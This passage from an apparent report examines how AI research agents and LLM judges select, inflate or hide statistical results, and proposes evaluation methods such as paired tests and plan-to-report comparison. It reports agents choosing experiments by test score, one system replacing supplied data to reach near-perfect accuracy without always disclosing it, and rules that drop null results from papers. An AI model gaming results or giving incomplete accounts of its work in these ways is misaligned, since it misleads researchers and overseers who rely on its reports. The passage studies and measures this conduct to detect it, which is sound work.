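Controlled tests can measure the missing rates. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper.

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit methods to the training set, choose among them using the validation set, and use the test set once, to measure how well the chosen method works. Someone who picks the method with the best test score and then reports that score makes the same mistake as someone who picks the best of ten age bands and reports its uncorrected p-value.

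Each system ran 20 projects on an artificial task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. From each project, Luo and colleagues took five experiments that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test sets. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each system chose an experiment to report 200 times with the original scores and 200 times with the reversed ones. The table gives the percentage of choices.

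| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 |

A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices both times, but the AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results about half the time. Part of the fault lies in the software, which shows test scores to the component that makes the choice. Developers could withhold them. With the reversed scores, some reluctance to report an experiment that does well on validation and terribly on the test set is also reasonable, because such an experiment looks broken.

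This selection inflates results more when the test set is smaller. If five methods are all 70% accurate and their errors are independent, the best score among them would average about 75% on a test set of 100 examples and about 70.5% on one of 10,000.

Other tests found little sign that the systems deliberately chose flattering measures. Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that one looked worse. When the prompt listed a particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was less favourable. An evaluator who saw only the other ten papers, where the reported measure was more favourable, might have suspected cherry-picking.

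The AI Scientist v2 also replaced or cut down the supplied data in 5 of 20 runs. Four of those runs reported accuracies of 97 to 100%, although deliberate errors in the supplied labels limited legitimate scores to about 70 or 80%. The finished papers did not always disclose the change. An automated checker caught 32% of the cases of selection by test score when it read only the papers, and 67% when it also had the logs and code. Both systems date from 2025 and used models that are now old, so these rates may not apply to current systems.

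### A safeguard that hides the null result

Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *OmniScientist*, describe a newer research system with explicit rules against selective analysis. The agent must count every statistical test it ran and correct for that number. The headline result must survive the correction and have a clear effect size. If no result qualifies, the agent should report a mixed or null verdict.

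These rules would rule out the original age-band claim, because its p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.33 after correction for eleven tests (one overall and ten by age).

Under another rule, the agent must put any failed or weak analysis, including a failed primary one, on a list of "demoted" results. Each one stays in the run's log, but according to the instructions, "the paper does not mention it".

Suppose the invented trial has the same overall totals, but the age band now has 35 heart attacks on placebo and 17 on the drug. The p-value for the band is about 0.003, or 0.033 after multiplying by eleven, so this result can be the headline. The overall result still has p = 0.78, so the agent demotes it. The paper then reports an 18-point benefit in patients aged 60 to 64, correctly adjusted for eleven tests, but omits that the drug made no detectable difference overall.

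The correction limits how often chance produces a significant band, but it does not make up for the missing overall result. Under the same shrinkage assumption as before, a reader who knew that result would estimate a benefit of about 2 points in this band, while a reader of the paper sees only the 18-point gap. The correction also makes the surviving results more exaggerated, because a band of this size now needs a gap of about 16 points to count as significant, up from 11.

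The software enforced the omission rule 51 times across 26 of the 36 projects, each time sending the agent back for leaving a non-significant analysis in the paper. Li and colleagues interpret this as the agent trying to present weak results as findings. But the rule applies to any non-significant analysis other than the headline one, so it would also reject a sentence that honestly reported a null result. Across all 36 projects, the agents demoted 67 analyses, about a fifth of the total. The published counts do not show how many of these were primary.

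The system does not always hide null results. One project's headline finding was that a 2.8-point difference in accuracy between two galaxy surveys was not significant. In another project, on earthquake recordings, the data refuted a hypothesis about instrument types, and the agent reported this even though it led with a different finding. A reader who suspects an omission can also check the log, which keeps every demoted analysis.

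There is little evidence that the rules prevent false claims. Two AI judges gave the papers an average of 7.7 out of 10 for factual accuracy, but that score measures whether the numbers in a paper match the agent's record, and leaving out a null result does not lower it. A better test would be to run the system on null data with and without the rules and count the papers that claim an effect, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

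The counting rule may also miss tests that were never listed as analyses, which would leave them out of the correction. The agent states the count itself, and the software checks that the count includes the demoted analyses. The average project executed code about 32 times but listed only about nine analyses. A simple fix for the omission rule would be to require every paper to report the primary result, whatever it was, before any other finding.

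### Trying to break the claim

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose that papers include the evidence against their claims. Under their falsification-first standard, anyone who uses an agent to support a claim from existing data must also use it to look for ways the claim could fail. Researchers could once object that such checks took too long, but an agent can try to refute an analysis as easily as it can produce one. Journals could require runnable code, and reviewers could have their own agents try to refute the main result.

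A critic agent would test the age-band claim by running the interaction test, correcting for ten comparisons and trying slightly different age limits. It would also cite the null overall result as obvious evidence against the claim, whereas OmniScientist's rules would remove that result.

To show the need for the standard, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same data from an American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. The first reported that each additional 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D was associated with a symptom score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second reported essentially no effect (p = 0.855).

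These results conflict less than their p-values suggest, because the second agent's confidence interval contains the first agent's estimate. In the same units, the second agent's estimate was 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher.

Fa and Culjak do not test whether their standard reduces false claims. They point to POPPER, a 2025 system that repeatedly tries to refute a hypothesis while controlling the rate of false positives. But its developers describe a false positive in which the agent mistook a significant genetic association for evidence of gene regulation.

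A determined critic can also reject a true claim. Anyone who tested aspirin separately for each pair of star signs could use the result for Gemini and Libra to argue that aspirin doesn't work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied dropped promising hypotheses after small, weak tests, so more attempts at refutation would not necessarily have improved the agents' papers. A critic, too, should count its tests and report how likely each was to detect a real problem.

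### Deciding in advance

A fixed analysis plan specifies which result will answer the question before anyone knows which result looks best, so a later search through age bands cannot change the primary analysis. Trying to refute the result can complement the plan, since a badly chosen primary analysis can still mislead.

The clinical evaluation gives some evidence on whether agents follow a plan. When Claude wrote its own plan, only two of nine runs selected the right set of eyes for the first outcome. When the researchers supplied a detailed plan, seven of the eight completed runs did. In that plan, the researchers also told agents to leave the number of injections out of the statistical model and explained why, but every run that adopted the plan's method for handling repeated visits included it. In four runs, the estimated hazard ratio for starting vision was between 1.22 and 1.26, compared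 with 1.43 in the published analysis.

The researchers conclude that people should check the model's formula against the plan. A plan can also fail when the agent runs the planned calculations but doesn't follow the plan's rule for reaching a verdict. This probably happened in several of Claude Code's runs on immigration when the prompt asked for supporting results.

The plan's timing also matters. OmniScientist's agent inspects the data before it writes its hypothesis, and its instructions encourage it to develop ideas from patterns in the data. This is the forking paths problem again. An agent that had already seen heart attacks broken down by age could "pre-specify" the 60-to-64 band as its primary analysis. It would then have no null result to demote, and it would appear to have made no other comparisons.

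An agent can avoid fixating on a single significant subgroup result by writing its plan before opening the data, or by testing its idea on data it has not seen. In one OmniScientist project, the agent noticed that the lungs of children with pneumonia looked patchy on X-rays and devised a measure of patchiness. The difference between sick and healthy children was almost the same in images set aside for testing (1.29 standard deviations) as in the development images (1.26), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Both sets came from the same collection, though, so the difference could still reflect something peculiar to it.

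## How evaluators identify fixation in a report or a reasoning trace

An evaluator who checks an agent's report has to find out which results the conclusion depends on, and whether those results can support it. The report may leave out most of what the agent did, so the evaluator also needs the log or the reasoning trace. The check has five steps:

1. State the question and the primary analysis that answers it.
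2. List every analysis in the trace, including tables that the agent looked at without running a test.
3. Compare that list with the report and note what is missing.
4. Find the result that carries the conclusion.
5. Remove that result and ask whether the conclusion still follows from the rest.

### Two answers to the same question

Suppose an agent has the raw data from the invented trial and must answer the neutral question of whether the drug prevents heart attacks. It tests for an effect in the whole sample, then in men, women, smokers and non-smokers, and finally in each of the ten age bands. It might write either of these answers.

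| Fixated answer | Sound answer |
|---|---|
| Although the overall reduction in heart attacks did not reach significance, the drug cut them by 43% in patients aged 60 to 64 (17 against 30, p = 0.03). Arteries stiffen at this age, which may explain the stronger response. Doctors should consider the drug for this group. | The trial does not show that the drug prevents heart attacks (195 against 200, p = 0.78). The true effect could be anything from 3 points of harm to 4 of benefit. One of 15 tests was significant, in patients aged 60 to 64 (17 against 30, p = 0.03). Chance could easily produce one such result, so it is at most a reason for another trial. |

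Both answers mention the primary analysis, which compares 195 heart attacks with 200. The fixated answer mentions two of the 15 analyses in the trace. A short answer can leave out the other 13, but the reader needs to know that the age band was one of many analyses, and the sound answer includes this in a few words.

In a long report, it can be harder to tell which result the conclusion depends on. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics*, the protocol for a survey of cancer trials, uses criteria by Sun and colleagues for grading how strongly a report makes a subgroup claim. Two reviewers independently note whether the claim appears in the abstract, the abstract's conclusion or the discussion, whether the wording strengthens or softens it, and whether the report adds a caution. They then grade it as no claim, a suggestion, a claim of a likely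 effect, or a strong claim. The fixated answer makes a strong claim, because it bases its recommendation on the age band and its only cautious word, "may", applies to the mechanism.

For the last step, the evaluator deletes the age band from the fixated answer. The remaining evidence, an overall p-value of 0.78 and 13 unremarkable tests, gives no reason to recommend the drug to anyone. If the evaluator deletes the overall result instead, the recommendation is unaffected, which shows that the agent gave that result no weight. The sound answer's conclusion depends on the overall result and would hold without the age band.

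This step shows only what a conclusion depends on. A report on a clearly positive trial also depends on one result, its primary analysis, and that is not fixation. A conclusion can occasionally depend on a subgroup justifiably, so the evaluator needs a way to tell a credible subgroup effect from a chance finding.

### When a subgroup effect is credible

Medical researchers have written many sets of criteria for judging subgroup claims. *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension* uses ten questions that Sun and colleagues published in 2012 as an update to two earlier lists. Four questions are about the study's design, two about its analysis, and four about the context that might support the claim. The questions don't produce a final score, so evaluators have to weigh the answers themselves.

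A newer tool, ICEMAN, does produce an overall rating. *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) describes how ICEMAN was built. "Effect modification" means that a treatment's effect differs between groups. According to the GRADE Working Group (2020), the developers found thirty earlier sets of criteria, none of which fitted their own framework. A panel of 15 experts helped them narrow down the candidate criteria, and 17 potential users, including journal editors, tried the resulting tool. For a randomised trial, ICEMAN has five core questions with four possible answers each, and the user then rates the claim's credibility on a scale from very low to high.

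The age band does badly on the main criteria.

| Criterion | Patients aged 60 to 64 |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers predict the effect and its direction? | No, the agent found it by searching |
| Did they test only a few subgroups? | No, it ran 14 subgroup tests |
| Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation? | No, p is 0.025 before correction and 0.25 after allowing for ten bands |
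| Did earlier evidence support the effect? | No, the agent offered a mechanism only after seeing the result |
| Has another study found the same effect? | No |

The direction matters because a vague prediction is easy to fulfil. A researcher who predicts that the drug's effect will vary with age can claim success if any of the ten bands shows an unusual benefit or an unusual harm. That makes twenty ways to be right by chance, compared with one for a researcher who predicts a larger benefit at 60 to 64. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, a review of studies that pool patients' records from several trials, recommends stating the expected direction in the protocol and clearly separating planned analyses from later ones.

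The same review advises against cutting a continuous variable such as age into categories, because this discards information and the choice of cut points can bias the result. In the invented trial, for example, the p-value for ages 60 to 64 would have been about 0.07 if three of the 30 placebo patients who had heart attacks had been slightly older and fallen into the next band.

*Effectiveness of dual active ingredient insecticide-treated nets in preventing malaria*, a review of mosquito nets treated with two insecticides, shows why the interaction test is worth checking. The nets reduced malaria by 21% in rural areas, with a confidence interval that excluded no effect, and by 17% in mixed areas, with an interval that just included no effect. A fixated summary would claim that the nets work only in rural areas. But the interaction test for a difference between the areas gave p = 0.94, and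 the reviewers rated the credibility of a difference as very low and presented only the overall effect. They also noted that ICEMAN is not meant to rule out a true difference.

Some subgroup effects are real. Cetuximab and panitumumab are bowel cancer drugs that block a receptor through which tumour cells receive growth signals. Some tumours have a mutation in KRAS, a gene for a protein further along the same signalling pathway, and the mutation keeps the signal on even when a drug has blocked the receptor. Randomised trials of both drugs found a benefit only in patients whose tumours lacked the mutation. Doctors now test for such mutations before prescribing either drug.

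A model that recommended cetuximab only for patients without the mutation would be right to base its conclusion on a subgroup. Any evaluation of fixation needs some cases like this, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by dismissing every subgroup. Allen and Peterson's simulated hospitals, with real price rises in three of the six departments, could serve the same purpose for agents that analyse raw data.

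### Removing one line from the evidence

Evaluators can use a paired test to see what the model would have concluded without the subgroup result, which even a careful reading of one answer cannot show. They give the model two versions of the same trial report, identical except that only one includes the sentence about patients aged 60 to 64, and compare the verdicts.

The overall totals are the same in both versions, so the model's estimate of the drug's effect on patients in general should barely change. For patients aged 60 to 64, the estimated probability that the drug helps should rise a little, from about 58% to 74% under the shrinkage assumption used earlier. A model that jumps to 98%, or starts recommending the drug, has given the sentence too much weight.

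Answers vary from run to run, so one pair of runs is not enough. If a model recommends the drug in 10% of runs without the sentence and 30% with it, an evaluator needs about 60 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Other versions of the prompt can show what the model is responding to. One could list all ten age bands, and another could attribute the same numbers to people born under Gemini. A careful reader would discount the star sign result a little more, because no evidence from outside the trial could support it. If the age band result has a large effect on the model's recommendations and the star sign result has none, the model is probably relying on how plausible the subgroup sounds.

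Yun and colleagues' spun and neutral abstracts come close to this design, but the two versions also differed in wording and conclusions. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter paired test in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, such as medical scans and charts, and changed only the explanation accompanying each answer. Neither study isolates the effect of a subgroup result.

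On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 29.7% when they saw a plain justification, and 28.6% when they saw a reasoning trace. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

The judges also became less likely to reject correct answers, which is why Cai and colleagues included both kinds. Let *w* be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, *r* the share of right answers that it rejects, and z the function that converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Then

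ability to tell right from wrong: d′ = z(*w*) − z(*r*)

reluctance to accept: c = ½ [z(*w*) + z(*r*)].

Adding a reasoning trace reduced the average *w* from 0.424 to 0.286 and the average *r* from 0.233 to 0.117. Computed from these averages, d′ rises only from 0.54 to 0.63, while c falls from −0.46 to −0.88. The judges became more willing to accept any answer but barely better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge separately and reached the same conclusion. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so it would not have revealed the problem.

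A paired test for fixation could use the same calculation. Evaluators would need null trials in which a subgroup result is significant by chance, and trials with a genuine subgroup effect, such as those of cetuximab. They would present each trial to the model with and without the subgroup result. A model with good judgement would change its recommendation mainly when the effect is genuine, whereas one that is too easily swayed by subgroup results would recommend the treatment more often in both kinds of trial.

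Cai and colleagues also checked whether any extra text would have had the same effect. An explanation with no specific content made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, so length alone was not persuading them. Evaluators could run the same check on a trial report by adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about where the researchers recruited the patients. An explanation of a wrong answer in the image experiment is only an argument, whereas a subgroup result is real but weak evidence, so evaluators have to decide in advance how large a shift is reasonable.

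### Automatic comparison of plans and reports

Reading thousands of traces by hand is slow, so evaluators often use another model as a judge. The narrowest task they might give it is to compare the planned primary analysis with the one in the report. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* tests a similar task, in which a model classifies whether a published trial's stated primary outcome matches an outcome the trial reported. "Blood pressure" and "systolic blood pressure" count as different, for example, because the second is narrower.

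The best system combined the votes of three small models. It agreed with the human labels on 90% of 2,496 pairs, but answering "different" every time would have scored 79%. Corrected for chance, the agreement was about 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels came from a single annotator, who consulted experts, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. In earlier work, an older kind of language model trained specifically on labelled pairs did better, but that version of the data still contained duplicates.

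The 90% would probably not hold for ordinary reports. In the test set, 79% of the pairs were mismatches because of how the researchers collected them. The system caught about 93% of these but wrongly flagged about 21% of the matching pairs. If only one report in ten had switched its outcome, about two-thirds of the reports it flagged would be false alarms.

The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better, but the test covers only part of the third step. The models did not have to find the outcomes in the trial reports, and the test did not include subgroups. The fixated answer above would pass this kind of test because it reports the planned outcome, heart attacks, and correctly states that the overall result was not significant.

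When asked to explain their decisions, the models gave useful explanations more than half the time, but about one in ten explanations contained invented information. So an evaluator should check a judge model's explanations against the original text before relying on them.

### Labelling a correct answer that the model abandoned

Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, used GPT-5 as a judge to find overthinking in mathematics. They gave it the problem, the correct answer, and the full trace of a model that had answered incorrectly. They told it to assign one of four labels: overthinking, logical error, arithmetic error, or a category for formatting and everything else. If the correct answer appeared anywhere in the trace, the label had to be overthinking.

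The judge agreed with human annotators on more than 95% of a subset of errors. That figure may be optimistic, because Lotfi and colleagues adjusted the judge's prompt until agreement reached this level and do not mention a separate check on new examples. Using this judge, they found that overthinking explained 19 of the 72 errors a small model made on 500 problems. After they compressed the model by storing its weights less precisely, overthinking explained 139 of its 265 errors.

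Adapting the prompt by replacing the correct answer with a sound verdict, such as "the trial does not show that the drug works", would make the rule too broad. In nearly every trace about the invented trial, the model will state early on that the overall result is not significant. The judge would therefore label nearly every fixated answer as overthinking, including those in which the model never took the null result seriously. A better prompt would have the judge decide whether the model had drawn a conclusion from the overall result before it turned to the age band, and whether anything it learned afterwards justified a change. Evaluators would need to test human agreement again for that question, since it takes more judgement than finding a number in a text.

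### Judges that believe the trace

Giving a judge the full trace has a drawback, because the trace contains the arguments that misled the first model. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges of other models' solutions. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer or a worked solution, and the reasoning it had to mark. It gave its verdict either in at most ten tokens or after reasoning at length.

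On one set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B judged solutions with 96.0% accuracy when it gave quick verdicts, but 85.5% when it reasoned at length. The new errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. The model followed the plausible steps and accepted the wrong answer, even though it had been given the correct one. Laddha and colleagues call this "reasoning sycophancy".

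This error analysis centres on one model with 3 billion parameters. Elsewhere, long reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6% on a test of identifying whom a pronoun refers to. Judging a subgroup claim is probably closer to that task than to comparing two numbers, so a ten-token verdict would be a poor remedy. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 60 to 65% of the best judges' mistakes.

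Laddha and colleagues measured those accuracies against a program. On a separate task, rating the quality of summaries, the best judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.52 with human ratings. Adding judges barely helped on the right-or-wrong tasks, because the top judges tended to make the same mistakes. The best panel of three scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge. Debate between judges reduced accuracy, as some that had started with the right verdict changed it to match the others.

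Stronger judges use a trace differently. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked judges to mark answers to factual questions, with and without the reasoning. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, which was right only 23.2% of the time. The table converts their results into separate percentages for wrong and correct answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, answer only | Correct answers rejected, with reasoning |
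|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 16 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 11 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 9 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 9 | 44 |

Reading the reasoning made Qwen3-8B accept nearly everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught far more wrong answers but also rejected 44% of the correct ones, so part of its improvement came from being stricter with every answer. A judge like this might catch most fixated reports but also reject many sound reports of real subgroup effects. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, every judge, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept wrong answers.

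The steps that judges miss tend to sound reasonable but be hard to check. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested whether judges could detect altered steps in chains of reasoning. When o4-mini missed one, its explanation typically affirmed that the step followed, without checking it. The model did better when the step contained a concrete mathematical expression. In the fixated answer, a judge could easily check that 17 is 43% less than 30, but would find it much harder to verify the sentence about stiffening arteries, which makes the age band persuasive.

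An evaluator can reduce this risk by splitting the work between two judges. One could list the analyses from the log, and the other could receive that list and the conclusion without the model's arguments. If the second judge approves the conclusion only after reading the arguments, a person should review the case. The evaluator should test the judge on reports with known faults and on reports of genuine subgroup effects, and publish both error rates.

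### Where the trace and the answer differ

A trace can contain a sound interpretation that the final answer doesn't reflect. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put Qwen3-32B under adversarial pressure to change its answers. In one set of questions, the model changed its answer 12% of the time when it reasoned first. In 51% of those cases (confidence interval 39–62%), the trace still reached the correct answer.

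Another copy of Qwen3-32B extracted the conclusion from each trace without seeing the question or the correct answer. This kept it from solving the problem itself and attributing its own solution to the trace. But it read at most 6,000 characters, so if truncation removed the end of a long trace, it would have missed a late change in the conclusion.

An evaluator who read only the traces would have passed about half of these changed answers. An evaluator could make the same mistake with the invented trial if the trace ended by dismissing the age band but the report recommended the drug anyway. In the third step, the evaluator therefore compares the trace with the report instead of judging either one alone.

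A trace may also omit the real cause of a verdict, because nothing guarantees that the text a model generates includes everything that influenced its answer. A model might favour the age band because the user seemed to hope for good news, yet write only about arteries. An agent's log is more reliable for counting analyses, since the software records each piece of code as it runs, but the log does not record why the agent preferred one result to another.

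Evaluators can test a suspected cause by changing it, as in the experiments that varied only the prompt. In the paired test, they change the subgroup result and need to see only the model's answers.
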